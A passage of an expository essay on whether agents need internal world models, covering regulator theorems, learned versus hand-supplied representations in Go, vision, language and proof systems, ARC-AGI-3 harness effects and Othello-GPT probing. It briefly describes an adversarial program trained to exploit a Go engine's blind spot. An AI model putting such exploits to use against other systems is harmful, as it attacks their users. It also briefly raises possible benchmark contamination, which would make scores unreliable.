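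The theorem covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby concede that others may be just as successful without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper doesn't strictly show what its title claims, even on its own terms.

A more serious problem is that the rule may contain no information about the system. Imagine a water tank whose level changes with the rain when its lid is open and stays constant when the lid is shut. The simplest optimal regulator always keeps the lid shut. It assigns one response to each kind of weather, so it counts as a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though the response never changes. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues make the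 same objection to rules that assign one action to every state. The measure of success is also odd, since a hunter who missed every bird would have an outcome entropy of zero, the best possible score.

A useful rule of this kind can be purely reactive. For example, a robot follows such a rule if it turns left whenever there is an obstacle on its right. Brooks could therefore have accepted the theorem without changing his views about robots.

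Control theorists proved a stricter result in the 1970s, the internal model principle. Ruffini (2025) explains it with a home thermostat in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. Suppose a house loses heat at a constant rate. To hold the room at exactly 20 degrees, the controller must keep the heater partly on even when the thermometer shows no error. A controller that keeps a running total of past errors can do this, because the total stops changing once the error reaches zero. The total ends up matching the heat loss, which the thermometer doesn't show, so the controller is using an internal representation of the heat loss. An ordinary on/off thermostat keeps no such total, and the temperature swings around the target. The principle concerns perfect control against a specified class of disturbances, mostly in linear systems, and doesn't cover an agent that must pursue many different goals.

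### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove that any agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have a world model. They define a world model as estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to any other state. Their theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent can see which state the world is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

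The agent receives a goal and chooses actions, always making the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal can also include alternative sequences joined by "or". Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability q, this agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is the failure rate. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

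Their proof is a method for questioning the agent. Suppose that a door opens half the time when a robot pushes it, and that an experimenter wants to recover this figure from the robot's behaviour. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then push the door 25 times and have it open at most k times
- turn right first, then push the door 25 times and have it open more than k times

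The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the likelier result, and its first turn shows which one it picked. As the experimenter repeats the question with larger values of k, the robot turns right at first and later switches to left. The switch comes near the median number of openings, so dividing the value of k at the switch by 25 gives an estimate of the probability. A robot with δ = 0.1 may pick the less likely result only when the two are almost equally likely, which here happens only at k = 12. It therefore switches at 12 or 13, and the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

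The theorem gives a guarantee for every transition in every such world. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with 25 attempts has a depth of 51, because each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the first turn adds one. Some values of the bound are:

| True probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
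| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 451 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

A hundred times as many attempts reduce the error by a factor of ten. Even an agent that succeeds at depth 451 only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must encode the probability to within 0.105. But for an event that happens one time in a hundred, the permitted error at depth 51 is twice the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and stay within that error.

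The assumption about competence is more demanding than it looks. The goals in the proof are bets about how often something will happen, so an agent that does well on them obviously has to encode something about the odds. Richens and colleagues describe them as simple navigation tasks, but people rarely want something like a household robot that opens a door at most 12 times out of 25. The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal of the given depth, though, because the proof uses only a small set of these bets for each transition.

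The theorem also assumes that the agent commits to a choice with its first move. If it could push the door a few hundred times before turning left or right, it wouldn't need to store the probability. The theorem therefore applies to agents that can't find out what they need to know when they act, and the case for doing without representations was already weakest for those agents. It doesn't apply to the evolved block-catching agents, because they had one fixed task and didn't receive goals.

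### Short-sighted agents and changing worlds

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model of this kind if it pursues only immediate outcomes. Suppose the robot's goal is always to open the door with its very next action. If pushing is more likely to work than pulling, the robot should push, whether pushing works 90 percent of the time or 9 percent. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can infer anything about the probabilities from the choices of even a perfect short-sighted agent.

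In most worlds, some actions work better than others, so an agent that always picks the best one has some information about its world. A goal that involves many attempts requires more information, because the agent has to compare the probability that an action works with a number, such as 12 out of 25, and not just with the probability that another action works.

The main theorem assumes that the world's probabilities never change. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related result, that agents able to adapt to changes in their environment must have learned what causes what. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world. If a barometer and the weather always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing whether one affects the other. But if somebody tampers with the barometer, an agent that treats it as the cause of the weather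 will make mistakes.

### A test with 20 states

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible results from any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps in this world, ten agents for each amount of training, and then applied a simplified version of the procedure to each agent.

With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Using deeper goals barely reduced the error for the least trained agents, which was still 0.155 at depth 600. This is presumably because the method was recovering what those agents had learned, which was itself inaccurate.

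All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, which require a minimum success rate on every goal. The method worked anyway, as long as an agent did well on average. This matters because no real agent is likely to meet those conditions.

However, the agents were model-based, meaning that each estimated the probabilities from its training steps and planned with those estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that the researchers knew was there. Testing agents that nobody had designed to contain a model would have been more interesting.

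### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make random choices and can't see the whole state of the world.

An agent that makes random choices must have a failure rate below one half. Otherwise it could toss a coin between turning left and turning right, which would give it at least half of the best possible success rate on every such bet without any information about the door. Below that limit, the error for a goal with m attempts is at most

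√(2p(1 − p)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For the door and a failure rate of 0.1, this comes to about 0.19 with 25 attempts and 0.013 with 2,500, compared with 0.105 and 0.0105 for an agent that doesn't randomise. An agent that randomises must still encode the probabilities, but an experimenter who questions it may get a less precise answer.

Surprisingly, the same bound holds when states are hidden, even if they all look identical to the agent and it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door as often as it needs to and only has to get the first turn right. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The result requires goals to be stated in terms of the true states. If the goals mention only what the agent can observe, and everything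 looks the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

The extension therefore doesn't show that an agent must track things it can't see. The theorem concerns the general rules by which the world changes, whereas the block-catching agents had to remember which way a particular block was moving. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about hidden parts of its world, and the question is still open for goals that the agent could recognise as achieved.

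Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose a jammed door opens one time in ten, and the robot can aim either for the door to open on one push or for a run of pushes that all fail. The chance of 21 failures in a row is about 10.9 percent, and of 22, about 9.8 percent. An optimal robot will therefore choose 21 failures over the single opening, but the single opening over 22 failures. These two choices alone show that the probability of the door opening on a given push is between about 0.0995 and 0.103.

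### Models in the eye of an observer

Virgo and colleagues repair the 1970 theorem differently, by changing what it means to have a model. They treat an agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that exchange actions and sensor readings. An observer decides which combined states of the two count as acceptable, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the acceptable states include a group that the pair never leaves once inside.

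For each internal state of the agent, the observer can list the environment states that occur together with it in this group, and call that list the agent's belief. After an action and a sensor reading, the agent moves to a new internal state with its own list. Virgo and colleagues prove that the new list always includes every environment state that is possible given the old list, the action and the reading. These beliefs change much as a careful reasoner's would, except that the agent may also forget things. An observer can interpret every good regulator this way.

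The model can be trivial, as Virgo and colleagues show with the example of a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the only belief the observer can attribute to it is that the world is in one of the acceptable states, and this belief never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one goes through many internal states, and the beliefs that the observer attributes to each would reflect what the detective has found out. Virgo and colleagues place many simple simulated agents between these extremes, including the one that Beer analysed. Their theorem applies so widely because it allows trivial models, so we can't use it to determine whether a task requires a substantial one.

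The observer also chooses where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which group of states to use, so another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same machine. The probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover are less open to interpretation, because anyone can check them by pushing the door. But the experimenter still has to supply the states and actions used to phrase the questions.

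Ruffini gives an algorithmic version of the 1970 claim. He measures the complexity of a record, such as a list of room temperatures, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A regulator is good if the record is simpler with the regulator on than off. It contains a model if the world can be described more briefly given a description of the regulator. Ruffini proves that if the regulator simplifies the record by Δ bits and shares M bits of information with the world, the probability of that combination of regulator and world, under a prior that favours short programs, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ).

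Good regulators that share little information with the world are therefore improbable under that prior, but not impossible. The lid on the water tank is one. It turns a complicated record of water levels into a constant one, but it can't share more information with the weather than its short description contains. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so in practice one has to estimate it with ordinary compression software.

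### A recoverable model and a model in use

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, and that the agent may not use the model for planning or anything else. An agent may contain a world model in the same way that a table of sunrise times for a known latitude contains the tilt of the Earth's axis. The tilt can be worked out from the table, but no entry gives it, and people who use the table to plan an early walk don't need it.

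The 20-state world has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 25 bets for each combination, an engineer could store the right first move for every bet in a table of 50,000 entries. The routes between states would take a few hundred more. An agent that looked up its moves in these tables would do everything the proof requires. An experimenter could recover the probabilities from it, even though the agent never calculated with them and had no separate part that stored them.

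An agent that could handle all goals of that depth could hardly work this way, because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. It would probably need a compact store of information that it could use for many different goals, which would be more like a model that it consults. This is a reasonable guess, but it isn't part of any of the theorems. To find out whether a particular agent consults its model, researchers have to intervene inside it, as some have done with trained networks.

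The measure R wouldn't detect the model either. In a fully observed world, the sensors leave no uncertainty about the current state, so R is zero however much the agent has learned about the effects of its actions. R would also be zero for Hinton's family-tree network.

The theorems also don't establish who or what must have made the model. Conant and Ashby allowed that someone might build it explicitly or that it might develop as the regulator improved. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have *learned* its world model, but their proof starts with a finished agent, so it applies equally if engineers typed in the probabilities and wrote a planning program to use them. Their theorem therefore supports only one premise of the case for self-made representations, that flexible behaviour needs an internal model, and only for agents that must handle multi-step goals without first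 trying things out.

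## Whether learned representations outperform those that people supply

The theorems don't establish whether an agent's world model should come from training or from a programmer. Finding out which works better requires comparing machines that do the same job but contain different amounts of human knowledge. Engineers have built quite a few such machines, but they usually differ in other ways too.

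### What people can supply

People can choose a machine's goal, architecture and examples, and they can also supply its categories and the encoding of its inputs. They chose the goal and general architecture of every system below, so the systems differ mainly in their examples, categories and input encoding.

| System | Internal categories | Input | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Written by people | Logical statements | Few |
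| Older image classifiers | Features designed by people, final decision learned | Pixels | Labelled photographs |
| Concept bottleneck models | One layer named by people, the rest learned | Pixels | Photographs labelled with concepts and answers |
| AlphaGo Master | Learned | Go stones and hand-designed features | Human games, then its own |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learned | Go stones | Its own games |
| MuZero | Learned, including how the game changes | Game pieces or screen pixels | Its own games |
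| Language models | Learned | Text | Human writing, then often their own attempts |
| AlphaProof | Learned, but tied to a formal language | Formal statements | Human proofs, then its own attempts |

The table doesn't rank the systems by how much they formed their own representations. A language model learns from more human writing than anyone could read, and MuZero trained on no human games, but nobody wrote either system's internal categories.

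### Go without human games

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating expert games. People had also designed some of its inputs, such as whether a move would start a "ladder", a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

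AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A search program then uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The share of simulations that try each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour stronger moves than p does. When the game ends, z records the result as 1 or −1. Training reduces

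(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large weights. The network thus learns to predict the winner and to guess what the search would choose. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The score is weaker evidence about the value of human knowledge than it may seem, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better architecture. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network each added around 600 points on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 percent of games. A player with a 1,200-point lead would lose about one game in a thousand, so the architecture alone could explain the score.

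AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also judged positions partly by playing them out quickly, as the older program did, so the human games and features weren't the only differences. Still, human knowledge clearly wasn't necessary to play at this level, and it may have held Master back.

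The same researchers trained a copy of the network on human games alone. This copy predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, and it played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The experiment compares imitation with self-play, and it doesn't show that human games are a bad place to start.

Hand-designed inputs can also reduce the computing that training requires. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later played new variants more often, and researchers have taught grandmasters ideas drawn from its chess-playing relative, AlphaZero. But AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, which human beginners learn early, only late in training. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, learns from self-play but receives ladders and a few other features as inputs. Wu estimated that it could reach the same strength without these features,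 but would need roughly one and a half times as much computing.

Learned play can have gaps that a person would notice. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program. The attacking program won over 97 percent of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo didn't seem to detect the danger. A strong amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

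### A program that learned the rules

People had still given AlphaGo Zero the rules, the grid and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The rules mattered most, because the search used them to work out what the board would look like after each move. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned to judge positions without having to learn how moves change them.

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, also had to learn its model of how the game works. One part turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. Another takes this list and a possible move and produces the next list, along with any reward. A third uses a list to estimate which moves are promising and how well the game will go. The search looks ahead using these lists instead of the game's rules. Training doesn't require the lists to reproduce the board, so they can leave out whatever doesn't help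 predict rewards, good moves and results.

MuZero, which had to learn the rules, matched AlphaZero, which was given them, at chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and did slightly better at Go. Learning the rules therefore made little difference in these games, whose rules are easy to write down. The advantage was that the same method also set a new record on 57 Atari video games, for which nobody had written a convenient set of rules for the search to use. MuZero needed a lot of experience, though. DeepMind trained it on 20 billion screen images per Atari game, or about ten years of play at normal speed. People also still told it which moves were legal in the actual position, but not in the positions it considered when looking ahead.

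### From designed to learned image features

People can at least supply the exact rules of a board game, but photographs have no such rules. Until about 2012, most programs that recognised objects relied on features that engineers had designed. A popular method divided a picture into small cells and counted how many edges in each cell ran in each direction. A classifier then learned to use these counts to tell objects apart.

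In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The best entry with hand-designed features missed the correct answer 26.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than the previous year's winner. AlexNet, a neural network that learned its features from pixels, missed it 15.3 percent of the time. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was below 4 percent.

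AlexNet's first layer learned to detect edges and patches of colour, much as the features engineers had designed did. Its advantage probably came from the later layers, which combined edges into more complicated patterns that nobody had known how to write down. People still chose the 1,000 categories it had to tell apart.

AlexNet also had 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from. When data is scarce, structure that people supply can work better. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh trained image classifiers under privacy rules that limit how much a model can learn from any one picture. Simple classifiers with hand-designed features beat networks that learned everything from pixels, unless the networks had far more data or used features learned from public images. The same year, researchers at Google tested a network with almost no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong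 together. It did worse than networks with that assumption when trained on ImageNet alone, but better when trained on 300 million images.

### Making a network use human concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a compromise between the two approaches. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design in 2020 on photographs of 200 bird species. One part of the network scored each photograph for 112 attributes that people had named, such as wing colour and bill shape. Another part predicted the species from those scores alone. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct that score and the model will recalculate its prediction.

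An ordinary network identified about 82.5 percent of the birds. A bottleneck model whose two parts trained together identified about 80 percent, but the figure fell to 76 percent when the second part learned from the correct attributes instead of the first part's scores. On X-rays of arthritic knees, going through ten clinical concepts did not make predictions worse. That isn't very surprising, since doctors define the grade of arthritis largely by signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, whereas nobody defines a bird species by the 112 attributes used in the bird model.

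The 80 percent may overstate how well the human concepts work, because a network can pass extra information through its concept scores. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a network that scored whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used only those two scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. They tested it on images that contained no 4s or 5s, so both answers should have been no and the final decision should have been right only half the time. It was right about 69 percent of the time. The scores were decimals rather than yes or no, so a digit that looked slightly more like a 4 got a slightly higher score, and the part of the network that made the final decision had learned to use these differences. A layer labelled with human concepts may therefore also carry concepts that the network formed itself.

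### Learning from human text

Brooks complained that people had done the hard part before the program ran. His complaint could also apply to language models, where those people are the millions who wrote the text. The word "chair" already groups a throne with a bar stool, so a network that learns to predict the word gets a great deal of help in forming the category.

But people get most of their categories from other people too. Children learn from others what Tuesdays and second cousins are, and we usually still consider that understanding their own. Competence depends on whether the learner can go beyond what it was taught.

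Training by trial and error gives some evidence on this question. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model trained on mathematics and programming problems with rewards for correct answers and, at that stage, no worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek gave the next version some readable examples to start from.

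The practice may have brought out abilities the model already had. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in April 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. With one attempt, models trained by trial and error did better than the original models. With enough attempts, the originals solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training mostly made models produce good solutions more often, and that they could already find those solutions after learning from human text. But a month later, NVIDIA researchers reported that much longer training on a wider range of puzzles let a model solve some tasks that the original had failed however often it tried.

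Both results can be right, since the amount and variety of practice differed. Neither compares a language model with a system that learned from experience alone, and nobody has yet built such a system with anything like a language model's breadth. AlphaGo Zero could do without human examples because a game of Go has a winner and a computer can play millions of games, but most subjects people write about don't offer both a clear outcome and that much practice.

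### Games without instructions

A model trained on text could still form its own representation of something that no text describes. François Chollet and his colleagues designed a benchmark with this in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, but assume some basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

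The score depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and the machine takes 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25 percent, for that level. Later levels count for more. Testers stop a machine after about five times the human number of moves, so any level it finishes earns roughly 4 percent or more. The best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026 averaged 0.5 percent, so it finished almost no levels.

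Scores have risen quickly since then, but they also depend on the harness, the software that shows the model each frame, stores its notes and passes on its moves:

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
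| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning kept, old context summarised | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | NVIDIA's agent software | 85.1% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, as TNW itself did at first. Astra's comparable figure is 62.7 percent. The public games are also easier than the semi-private ones, so the last three rows are not directly comparable with the others.

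The standard harness limits what a model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time, and the harness dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Astra benefited even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent on the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves reasoning. That was well above its best score on the standard harness.

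This is about as close as the benchmark comes to testing the effect of removing a representation. The harness gave the model no hints about the games, so what it preserved was the model's own work. The experiment is imperfect because OpenAI trains its models to expect their earlier reasoning to be available, so a model may do badly without it partly for that reason.

The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses that supply more, showing them only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game, so a strategy that people had devised helped only where it fit the game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to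 every customer.

The encoding of the input may matter as well. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text-based games modelled on public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules, although a preview version had scored only 0.4 percent on the official semi-private games. The text versions weren't exact copies, because some puzzles are inherently spatial, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it in few moves. Even so, someone who turns a grid into short strings has already done a good part of the task by deciding which things on the screen are objects.

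The foundation's statement that "humans can solve 100 percent" of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public set. With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

It's harder to tell how new the games were to the latest models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but it scored below its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The same doubt applies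 to Astra, which came out later.

Astra's notes from its games are perhaps more interesting than its score. It invented a compact notation for each game. In one, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a plan to change the length of two coloured mechanisms, in that order. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on the screen. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) similarly reports that agents saved working models of 22 of the 25 public games as code. These are symbols and rules of the kind that Newell and Simon had in mind, but the AI models chose what they stood for, although people supplied the programming language.

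### Networks that write formal proofs

The best recent evidence in favor of symbols that people designed comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program checks that every step in a proof follows. A neural network can suggest steps by any method, because the checker will reject the invalid ones.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, combined a hand-written program with a neural network and used its own geometric language rather than Lean. The program deduced everything that followed from a diagram, and the network suggested extra points or lines to draw when the program got stuck. On 30 olympiad geometry problems, the program alone solved 14. It solved 18 with suggestions from rules that people had written, and 25 with the network's suggestions. The network was better than the rules at choosing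 what to draw, which takes ingenuity, but it relied on the hand-written program for the deductions.

AlphaProof, from the same company, worked in Lean and learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Their combined score was one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into the formal languages. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in all.

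A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems in ordinary prose, within the contestants' time limit. Harmonic's system Aristotle also solved five, writing its proofs in Lean. The formal language no longer led to a higher score, but a computer could check the Lean proofs in moments, while experienced graders had to read the prose ones. This difference matters more when the problem is open and the proof is long. In July 2026, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines that had been open for decades, and a claim like that has to be checked by a person or a computer.

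A checker guarantees only that the proof matches the formal statement. In November 2025 Aristotle proved a statement listed as one of Paul Erdős's open problems, and mathematicians then noticed that the listed version was easier than the one they had been working on. Lean couldn't have caught this mistake, which people made when they turned the question into symbols.

These systems support the more modest position that Lenat and Marcus had reached by 2023, but they give weaker support to writing knowledge in by hand. Lean works so well partly because mathematicians had already agreed on exact definitions, and nobody has exact definitions for cats or chairs.

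### Stronger players and necessary parts

Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, evaluated positions using criteria that people had largely written by hand. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, used a hand-written evaluation until 2020, by which time it was far stronger than any human player. A program can therefore play superhuman chess without forming its own representations. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, initially trained on positions that Stockfish had scored, and the program became even stronger. In 2024 they removed the hand-written evaluation but kept the hand-written search.

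Nobody has hand-written a program that recognises objects in photographs nearly as well as a neural network does. That may be because people can't put what they know about how things look into words. It may also be partly because researchers stopped trying soon after 2012, when networks did so much better. Even a large difference in performance isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

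The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to requiring a machine to form its own representations. A programmer wrote each game, so a person could supply a perfect model of it, but the test doesn't provide that model, so the player has to form its own. A machine is in the same position when it meets a situation its makers didn't foresee.

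## Whether trained networks represent the world or only patterns in their data

A network that predicts its data well may have formed a model of whatever produced the data, or it may instead have learned many correlations that happen to give the right answers. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, call these correlations "surface statistics". The two kinds of network can behave alike on familiar material, so researchers train networks on small worlds whose rules they know exactly, and then look inside the networks or change the conditions.

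### Reading a network and editing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that plays a board game represents the state of one square. They run the network on thousands of games and record the activity of one layer after each move. They label each recording with the true state of the square, train the probe on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. The network does not change while the probe is trained and tested. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activity, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

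A probe can accurately predict the board even if the network doesn't represent it. If the network's activity preserves the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board itself. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, whose activity also preserves some information about its input, and compare the two accuracies.

Albantakis's objection to R also applies here, since the information may be present without affecting anything. The smallest network in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) had a single layer and learned to choose legal moves in the board game Othello about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe could read the board from that layer about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, but the small network didn't use this information to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer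 network did.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers stop the network partway through its calculation, change its internal activity until the probe's reading corresponds to a different fact, and let the network finish. Then they check whether the output is what they would expect if the new fact were true. They need a specific prediction because almost any large disturbance will change the output somehow.

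### A network that received only Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which a list of moves doesn't include.

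Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token with a random initial code, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

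They then trained nonlinear probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. At the seventh of the network's eight layers, the probes got 1.7 percent of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26.2 percent wrong on an untrained network. Linear probes on the trained network got more than 20 percent wrong at every layer.

To test whether the network used this board, the researchers edited it. If the disc on E6 was white, they changed the activity x step by step until the probe reported black:

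x′ = x − α·∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the edited board, and α is the step size. This is gradient descent on the network's activity, with the weights held fixed. The researchers had to repeat the edit in each later layer because the network partly restored the old colour from activity they hadn't edited.

The researchers compared the legal moves on each edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions, and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with the 2.68 it would have made if it had ignored the edits. On another 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The result for impossible boards is more impressive because the network can't have relied on similar positions from its training.

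Othello-GPT receives the whole list of moves at every step. That list determines the board, so R measured against it would be zero. By that test, the network resembles one that labels still images. But its internal representation of the board can be wrong, and when researchers altered it to make it wrong, the network chose moves that fit the altered board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed more because of the categories the researchers chose than because of the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes trained to read whether a disc was black or white.

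This makes sense, because the network had to predict moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for each. The next move depends on which discs belong to the player making it. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine two yes-or-no facts in that way. The nonlinear probes of 2022 had therefore been translating the network's categories into the researchers'.

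Editing the network's representation of the board became simple with the right categories. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the direction for "mine" to the network's activity, and the network then made an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and led to only 0.02 errors.

The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does, though. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in these positions, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler rule at once.

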